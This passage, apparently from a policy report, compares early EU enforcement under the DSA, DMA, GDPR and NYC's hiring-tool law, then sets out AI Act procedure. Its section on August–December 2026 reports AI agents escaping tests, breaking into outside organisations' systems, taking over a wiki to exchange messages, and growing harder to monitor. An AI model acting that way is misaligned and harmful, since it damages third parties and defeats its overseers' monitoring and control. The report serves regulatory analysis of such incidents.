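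The first company the Commission pursued under the Digital Services Act was X, formerly Twitter. The Commission designated X as a very large platform in April 2023 (Goodwin, *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA*, 2025), and the strictest duties applied to it from late August. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The proceedings therefore began about four months after the duties took effect, and the fine came about 27 months after.

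The Commission did not publish the full decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, goes through the evidence in its 183 pages. It covers three breaches:

- **The blue checkmark.** Users had learned that the mark meant Twitter had confirmed who owned an account. X began selling it, and its reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. To find out what the mark now meant, a user had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a help page.
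- **The advertising archive.** Platforms must let the public search the advertisements they have shown. X made users wait three minutes and 20 seconds for each report, even an empty one. A French study found only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of users in the archive.
- **Researchers' access to data.** X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of them by May 2024.

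Under the coding rules used here, the checkmark is a substantive breach because the DSA forbids deceptive design, and the other two findings are transparency breaches. The case is therefore substantive when classified by its most serious breach.

The Commission had also opened the case over illegal content and disinformation on X, but Peers notes that it had not issued even preliminary findings on those subjects when it imposed the fine. It first finished the parts that an outsider could check, for example by timing a search of the archive or counting the clicks to a help page, and it called the breaches "self-explanatory". Data protection authorities had likewise begun with cases about street cameras and hidden settings. Fabbri suggests that harder accusations, such as the claim that TikTok's feed is addictive, may need other investigative methods.

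### From misleading design to poor risk assessment

The next two DSA fines concerned the risks that a service creates, so they are closer to the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million. According to its *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself. An independent organisation bought products from the site for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of certain chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child.

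A poor risk assessment counts as a substantive failing here, as it does in the table of AI Act duties, because Temu had written an assessment and the Commission fined it for underestimating a real danger. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that risk assessments were "not box-ticking exercises". A reader could fairly call the failing paperwork instead, and would then have to code the Temu fine, the second under the DSA, as procedural.

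The European Commission addressed Temu's risk assessment before its efforts to reduce the risk. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, it took the provisional view that Temu had also done too little to keep illegal products off its site. Comparing a company's written assessment with test results may be easier than proving that its safeguards were inadequate.

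In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, €550 million for both failings, in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress had not properly checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and it had overestimated how well its detection system worked, according to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. It also failed to punish sellers who repeatedly broke the rules, as TechCentral.ie's *EU fines Alibaba €550m over fake goods sold through AliExpress* (2026) reports. The fine was the third under the DSA and the largest so far, according to Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026).

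### Cases that ended without a fine, or have not ended

The first DSA case to finish ended with a commitment from the company rather than a fine. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok promised to stop offering them in the EU, and in August the Commission made the promise binding, 16 months before it fined X.

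The Commission later accepted commitments from TikTok on its advertising archive and from AliExpress on several issues. It issued preliminary findings against AliExpress at the same time, so the company could still be fined over the issues it had not settled. Peers found that only Chinese companies had reached such settlements by December 2025. Meta has since reached one on how users complain about content, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026).

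Other cases are moving slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and did not issue preliminary findings on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026. It argues that Meta neither assessed the risk of these advertisements properly nor did enough to reduce it, although Meta's first four annual risk reports had identified the problem (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In November the Commission also announced preliminary findings against TikTok (European Commission, 2026).

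The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It could therefore open a DSA case about ChatGPT's risks, which journalists might easily report as the first AI Act case.

### The first Digital Markets Act cases

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on competition in digital markets, applies to "gatekeepers", large companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. The first gatekeepers had to comply from 7 March 2024, and on 25 March the Commission opened investigations into Apple, Meta and Google.

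On 23 April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, as it announced in *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). Apple had restricted what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta had not given users a proper choice of a service that used less of their personal data. *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (Munch, 2025) describes the same breaches. Both are substantive, since each company did something the law forbids or withheld something it requires.

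These cases took 13 months, which Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* links to the law's aim of acting faster than ordinary competition law. It also helped that the Commission already knew Apple's practice well and that the evidence was largely in Apple's own terms for developers. In March 2024, just before the DMA's duties began, the Commission had fined Apple about €1.8 billion under competition law for similar restrictions on music apps.

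Google's case began on the same day and took more than twice as long. In July 2026 the Commission fined the company €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that Google had already proposed and begun testing changes. Talks about those changes may explain some of the extra time. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that Google was the third company fined under the DMA and that its total was the highest.

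### How fast the Commission was, and how much it fined

The table puts the fines under both laws in order of decision.

| Decision | Company | What went wrong | Type | Months from opening | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple (DMA) | Restricted app developers from promoting cheaper offers | Substantive | 13 | €500 million |
| April 2025 | Meta (DMA) | Did not offer a proper choice of a service using less personal data | Substantive | 13 | €200 million |
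| December 2025 | X (DSA) | Misleading checkmark; poor advertising archive; obstructed researchers | Substantive (also transparency) | 24 | €120 million |
| May 2026 | Temu (DSA) | Underestimated the risk of illegal products | Substantive | 19 | €200 million |
| July 2026 | AliExpress (DSA) | Assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products poorly | Substantive | 28 | €550 million |
| July 2026 | Google (DMA) | Favoured its own services; restricted app developers | Substantive | 28 | €890 million |

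The median for the Commission's decided DSA and DMA cases is about 22 months, compared with about 42 for the Irish data protection authority's cases against international technology companies. The one-stop shop does not apply to the Commission, but the comparison still makes the Commission look faster than it is, because the DSA and DMA are recent and their slowest cases, such as Meta's, are still open.

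In the Irish cases, most of the delay came before the authority had written a draft decision, whereas in the Commission's cases against X, Google and Temu, about half the time or more came after the preliminary findings. X received preliminary findings after seven months and a decision 17 months later. Google waited 12 months for preliminary findings and 16 more for the fines, and Temu waited nine months for findings and ten more for a decision. Preliminary findings therefore indicate where a case is heading well before the decision, although in Meta's scam advertising case they took more than two and a half years.

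The Commission sent Temu formal requests for information on 28 June and 11 October 2024, and opened proceedings on 31 October. The fine came 23 months after the first request.

The fines were small relative to the companies' worldwide sales. Apple's sales were about $391 billion in its 2024 financial year, so its fine was roughly 0.15% of sales, while the DMA allows up to 10%. Meta's fine was a similar share of its sales, and France's 2019 fine against Google was about 0.05% of Google's.

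### What happened in court

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission said it would defend the decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press). AliExpress also said it planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*), as did Apple in 2025 (ITPro, *Apple, Meta hit back at EU after landmark DMA fines*). By contrast, Temu submitted a plan for a better risk assessment, which the Commission accepted in October 2026, and has four months to produce an interim version (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*).

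Companies have also gone to court earlier, over whether the laws apply to them. The General Court rejected challenges by the retailers Zalando and Amazon and the pornography site Stripchat to their designations under the DSA. Zalando and Amazon have appealed. In July 2026 the court also upheld Apple's designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and its iPhone software, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

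Amazon made the broadest challenge, arguing that the DSA's special rules for large platforms violated its rights to run a business, own property, receive equal treatment, express itself and keep its affairs private. According to Peers, the court accepted that the rules interfered with some of these rights but held that the public interest justified the interference. An AI company that challenged the AI Act's extra duties for the most capable models would probably face similar reasoning.

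The Commission has also lost in court. The General Court annulled its decisions on the fees that Meta and TikTok must pay towards their own supervision, and the Commission appealed. In June 2026 the court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace under the DMA, but this had little practical effect because the Commission had withdrawn the designation a year earlier, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

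An older competition case gives the best idea of how a large Commission fine holds up on appeal. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.343 billion for restrictions it placed on makers of Android phones. The General Court cut the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026. About 95% of the fine survived. One case cannot establish how much of a fine usually survives, but this one shows that a fine can remain uncertain for about eight years.

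### How product inspectors find failures

The national authorities enforcing the AI Act will work under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which sets general rules for inspecting products. Inspectors cannot test everything on sale, so they choose products by risk. They consider the potential danger of the type of product, any past violations by the seller, consumer complaints and customs findings.

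Inspectors often begin by checking documents. Many products need a written declaration, the manufacturer's name and address, and a CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that the product meets EU rules. Inspectors can then take or buy samples, anonymously if necessary, and send them to a laboratory. In a joint campaign, authorities from several countries choose one type of product, such as a toy or charger, collect samples in their own markets and compare the results.

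These checks find paperwork faults, such as a missing manufacturer's address, and physical dangers, such as a charger that gives electric shocks. A product can have either problem without the other. Inspectors can spot a missing mark in minutes but need a laboratory to prove an electrical danger, so such checks are likely to find many paperwork faults, even if those matter less to consumers.

Public counts can hide cases about missing documents. Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, recorded 4,137 alerts in 2024. It warns other countries about risks, so a product that merely lacks a document should not appear there. A researcher who counted only alerts would conclude that inspectors mostly find real dangers, even though the full inspection results could show the opposite.

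Inspection failure rates are also a poor measure of the whole market, because inspectors look for products they suspect will fail. The tests on Temu's chargers and toys have the same weakness. They proved that dangerous products were easy to find on the site, which was enough to show that Temu had underestimated the risk, but they did not measure what share of its products was dangerous.

Product safety cases usually end differently from cases against technology companies. A seller who lacks a document normally gets a chance to supply it. If the product is dangerous, the authority can order the seller to withdraw or recall it, and a fine may follow under national law. Most of this happens without publicity. A national authority's first finding under the AI Act could likewise end with a provider correcting a missing disclosure after receiving a letter, with no press release.

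### Data protection cases against AI companies

#### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. The New York Times brought the company to wide attention in January 2020. In February 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the tool unlawfully. One of the first European fines over Clearview was therefore imposed on a customer, which the AI Act would call a deployer.

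Privacy groups, including noyb, filed complaints against Clearview in several countries in May 2021. Clearview had no office in the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply and each authority could act alone.

| Authority | Year of fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for not obeying the order |
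| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The authorities found that Clearview had no legal basis for using images of people's faces, and some also punished it for failing to inform people or answer their requests. The repeated fines show that acting quickly is easier than making a company comply. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it, and the authorities appear to have collected little or nothing.

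A tribunal overturned the British fine in October 2023, ruling that the British authority had no jurisdiction over services for foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal largely sided with the authority and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

The AI Act now bans what Clearview did, so authorities would no longer need to argue about legal bases. They would still have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in the EU.

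#### OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. Shortly before the order, a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after giving people more information, adding a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asking their age.

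The fine took much longer. The Garante sent OpenAI its accusations in January 2024 and announced a €15 million fine that December, in a decision dated 2 November. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, had not informed people properly, had no adequate way of checking users' ages and had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 data breach. The case thus included all three types of violation, and the most serious was substantive. The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign.

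Like Google in the French case, OpenAI had no European headquarters when the case began, so Italy could act without waiting for Ireland. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine while it considered the appeal, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

#### Replika

In February 2023 the Garante also ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop using Italians' data because it was worried about risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025, 26 months later, it fined the company €5 million. Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no effective check on users' ages. The Garante then opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained the model behind the chatbot.

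In both Italian cases, the authority first issued an emergency order and then imposed a fine around two years later. The order against OpenAI led the company to change ChatGPT within a month. Someone who looked only at fines would date the first Italian action against ChatGPT 19 months too late and might miss the measure that had the greater immediate effect.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

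New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws written specifically for automated decisions that have been in force for several years. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the previous year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten working days before using it.

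The law requires an audit but does not say how fair the tool must be. An employer could publish a result showing a large difference between groups and still comply with it, although other laws against discrimination would apply. Nearly every possible breach is therefore procedural or concerns transparency. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use can count as a separate violation.

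Lucas Wright and colleagues, from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society, had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. If a company has published no audit, its website doesn't show whether it is ignoring the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

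The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department in charge had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, staff misdirected most of the calls.

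The department does not appear to have announced any fine by then. It relied on complaints, as early GDPR enforcement often did, but rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them. An authority that relies on complaints about hidden algorithms may therefore bring its first case late or never.

### The four records compared

The months below run from the date the duties began to apply. The GDPR was already in force before the data protection cases, so their months run from ChatGPT's launch and from the press reports that exposed Clearview. A dash means there is no single start date or no known case.

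| Record | First case or result | Type | Months to opening | Months to decision | Size | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission: DSA | X | Substantive (also transparency) | 4 | 27 | €120 million | X went to court; larger fines for Temu and AliExpress |
| Commission: DMA | Apple and Meta | Substantive | Under 1 | 13 | €500 million and €200 million | Apple said it would appeal; Google fined €890 million |
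| Product inspection | Routine checks, with no single first case | Procedural and substantive | – | – | Often an order to correct or withdraw, without a fine | Alerts to other countries about dangerous products |
| Data protection: Clearview | Italian fine, a year after Sweden fined a user | Substantive (also transparency) | – | 25 | €20 million | Fines in other countries, with little sign of payment |
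| Data protection: OpenAI | Italian emergency order, then a fine | Substantive (also transparency and procedural) | 4 | 23 | €15 million | Court suspended the fine in March 2025 |
| New York City | No fine known by December 2025 | – | – | – | – | State auditors criticised the city's enforcement |

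## How an AI Act case proceeds and what had been done by December 2026

By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had used only the mildest of its formal powers over AI companies, the request for information. It had questioned more than 30 companies in August and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. It could also test a company's models, ask the company to withdraw them, and fine the company. It could take some of these steps before announcing a formal case.

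### A case about a model

The Commission acts through the AI Office and can begin by asking a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider must reply and remains responsible for any mistakes, even if its lawyers answer for it. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

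The AI Office can test the model if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for tests and fines. The European Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the source code and the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

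*Article 93* of the AI Act then allows the Commission to ask the provider to meet its basic duties, for example on documentation and copyright; to reduce a systemic risk, if a test has raised serious and well-founded concern about it; or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model on the European market, although Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models there and that its strongest power is the fine. His doubt that a restriction would achieve much while people can still reach the model online is more convincing. The Commission also depends on the provider to carry out a withdrawal, and Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that refuses.

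Before any of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about matters such as its testing and safeguards. If the model carries systemic risk, the company can offer commitments during the dialogue to reduce that risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no reason to go further. It ended the TikTok Lite case under the Digital Services Act in a similar way.

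#### Formal proceedings and the company's rights

The Commission needs to open formal proceedings only if it may want to impose a fine. It can request information, test a model or ask for its withdrawal without opening proceedings. In an emergency, it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening them. To do this, it needs evidence that points at first sight to a breach, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

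Article 94 gives providers of models the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. An authority must give reasons for a measure, explain how to challenge it and normally allow the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand.

The July rules add rights in proceedings that could end in a fine. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The company can then see every document the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the company names in advance, can normally read almost the whole file without redactions.

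If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them later, for example if the company gave misleading information or broke its commitments. The rules set no deadline for finishing a case, but the Commission cannot impose a fine more than five years after the breach, or after a continuing breach ended. Each step in the investigation, including a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

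#### The four grounds for a fine

The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models that has intentionally or negligently done any of the following:

- broken a duty the Act places on it
- ignored a request for documents or information, or given incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refused access to a model for testing

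The first ground concerns how a company develops and sells its models, and the others concern how it responds to the Commission. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company has made, including under the code of practice, a voluntary set of detailed rules for model providers.

### A case about an AI system

The AI Office follows a different procedure for models than for the AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. It would use the model procedure if OpenAI failed to publish a summary of its training data, and the system procedure if ChatGPT manipulated vulnerable users. The table draws on the articles above and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* and *Article 75c*.

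| | Case about a model | Case about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine | The AI Office opens an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach |
| Requests for information | The company must answer | The company must answer only if the AI Office asks by formal decision |
| Inspections | Access to the model | Access to the system and to the company's premises in the EU |
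| Commitments | Only for models with systemic risk | For any company in the AI Office's charge |
| Daily penalties | No separate power in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The biggest difference is that officials can enter a company's offices in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that it is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether it is necessary. If the AI Office finds a breach, it can also charge the company for the full cost of the investigation.

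Outsiders can prompt both kinds of case. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes three routes. Anyone can complain about an AI system that the AI Office oversees. People who work with AI companies can report breaches through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider, and if the complaint leads to proceedings, they may comment before the Commission closes the case. Two of the three routes require the person using them to give a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

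### A national case

A national market surveillance authority can act after a complaint or on its own initiative. Under Article 85, anyone with reason to think someone has broken the Act can complain to it. The authority can ask for documents and examine the system. If it needs information about the underlying model to judge a high-risk system and cannot get it, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*.

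If a company ignores an order to correct or withdraw a system and a national authority restricts it, the restriction can lead to an EU-wide ban within a few months. Other member states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the restriction counts as justified and the other member states must act against the system too. If someone does object, the Commission has six months to decide whether the restriction is justified, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

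Formal non-compliance, such as a missing registration or technical file, leads to a milder procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 83*, the authority gives the provider a deadline to fix the fault and can restrict the system if the provider misses it.

Because this procedure concerns high-risk systems, national authorities can mainly pursue prohibited practices and missing disclosures until December 2027. They could target an employer that uses software to read its staff's emotions, or a shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model and does not tell customers that it is a machine.

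Article 99 requires each country to write its own rules on penalties, which can include warnings, and to notify the Commission of those rules. Each country must also consider the interests of small firms and whether a penalty would threaten their survival, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. The same breach could therefore lead to a warning in one country and a fine in another.

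### What the Commission did between August and December 2026

The European Commission had dealt with AI companies informally for a year before it could fine them. It says that from August 2025 the AI Office received information from providers and discussed with them how to assess and reduce systemic risks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. Mätzler is a partner at a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, so this is a view from the companies' side.

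In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both had told the Commission before they told the public. On 31 July an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's powers to do so took effect two days later.

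#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. MLex reports that they went to more than 30 companies around the world. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the office asked how providers protect their models against security threats, whether they let outsiders test the models and how they monitor them after release. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. The Commission separately pressed companies that had published no summary of their training data.

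Borak (2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was likely to start with safety and security problems common to many providers, and the Office's questions fit that report. Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests in two October speeches, which are better evidence than the September blog post that described them.

The AI Office titled the documents "Simple request for information". The name is confusing because a company may lawfully ignore a simple request about an AI system, but the recipients had to reply to these because Article 91, which covers models, has no such exception.

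#### OpenAI's incident reports

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission later said the company had filed an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said such reports must be precise about what the company plans to do, but would not say when the Commission had received this one.

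The date matters because the agents had taken over the wiki in the spring, and providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, so unintended behavior that does no damage may not qualify.

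A second incident looks worse for OpenAI. In May its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. This is the clearest of the possible breaches that have become public, and under the coding rules it would be procedural. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone in May, so to punish OpenAI it would probably have to argue that the failure to report continued after 2 August.

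#### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged those documents insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays these details from the news site Rapporteur on 24 November. The summary describes a request for "additional information", so this may be a second round of questions.

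Google also disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, but the reports of the October requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January, while the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. The Commission could prepare proceedings while it reads the replies and still decide not to open them. By 6 December it had announced no proceedings or fines against any provider of general-purpose models.

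### Does the research exemption cover the break-ins?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer incidents. In the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A model goes on the market when someone first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business.

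The companies can argue that the Act regulates products and that an unreleased model is not yet a product. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an internal research model that it never released. If so, OpenAI could argue that the duties for models with systemic risk never applied to it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need updating if the exemption is that broad.

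The Commission reads the Act more widely. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission would judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty.

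Both of the Commission's arguments have weaknesses. A company that uses its own model in its own laboratory does not obviously supply it to anyone in the EU. The argument about a model's whole life is stronger for models that the company eventually releases than for those it abandons.

The Commission could also argue from the clause on real-world testing, since the agents reached real organisations. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment. But an accidental escape does not fit well with the Act's definition of real-world testing, which is a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data on whether it complies.

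The answer may depend on which models took part. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed two models had broken out, including its flagship, Sol. The exemption covers only what happens before a model goes on the market, so on the wording of the Act, the companies have the better argument for an unreleased model. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, tests on it would fall outside the exemption, and the Commission would have the better argument.

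The Commission could also avoid much of the dispute. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies have kept their promises under the code of practice. The code, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Commission could also charge either company with giving incomplete answers. Both sell other models in the EU, so they would find it hard to claim that the Act did not apply to them.

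Even if the exemption does not apply, both companies could argue that a fine would punish them retroactively, because they disclosed the break-ins in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission could reply that the duties had applied since August 2025, or that the failings behind the incidents continued after its powers began.

### Who is available to bring cases

The AI Office is small for the work it has taken on. Stan reported on 28 July that its evaluation unit had 36 staff, just over one for each company that received the August requests. Three days later, the Commission announced 38 additional people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Some people may be counted in both figures.

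The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The two groups total at most 74, less than half that number. Outside experts could help with testing, but officials must still write the findings and defend them in court. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs more resources, technical expertise and political backing.

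National authorities are harder to assess. Member states had to name theirs by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list still included only the eight countries that Marcelin counted. A country can have an authority without being on the list, and an authority may exist before national law lets it impose fines.

The countries whose plans are best known had reached different stages by early 2026:

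| Country | Position by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spain | A dedicated agency, AESIA, with power to fine since August 2025, according to El Plural |
| Italy | A law of September 2025 made the national cybersecurity agency the market surveillance authority |
| Finland | A supervision law took effect on 1 January 2026, with the transport and communications agency, Traficom, as coordinator |
| Ireland | The government had named 15 existing regulators and planned a central AI office |
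| Germany | The government had chosen the Federal Network Agency, but parliament had not yet passed the law |
| Netherlands | The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate had proposed to lead together, but there was no national law yet |

Of the six, Spain, Italy and Finland were therefore the best placed to bring an early national case. According to Uuk, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and the prohibited practices at an AI Board meeting on 18 November. This suggests some of them had started work, but Uuk mentions no national case or fine. A case could still exist, because an authority may settle one by letter without announcing it.

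## Where the GDPR record fits the AI Act and where it does not

Politicians compared the two laws before the AI Act existed. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the European Commission, and Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, both called for a GDPR for AI, according to Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the comparison made some sense, since both laws apply to many of the same companies and developers often train AI on data the GDPR protects. But they doubted it could answer their question of whether the AI Act would spread beyond Europe, partly because the GDPR reaches further outside the EU.

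Enforcement forecasts depend on other features of the two laws, such as who brings the cases and what starts them. Judging by these features, the GDPR record is a fairly good guide to the first national case under the AI Act but a poor guide to the first Commission case.

### Fines and targets

Both laws set maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover. Both also require fault before a regulator can fine the maker of a general-purpose model, so the Commission will have to give reasons for finding fault, the point on which Luxembourg lost its fine against Amazon.

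During negotiations, lawmakers raised the AI Act's maximum fine for the worst breaches from 6% of turnover in the 2021 draft to 7%, but cut it from 4% to 3% for most others and from 2% to 1% for misleading an authority. As a result, a large company risks a higher fine under the GDPR for unlawfully training a model on personal data (4%) than under the AI Act for neglecting that model's systemic risks (3%).

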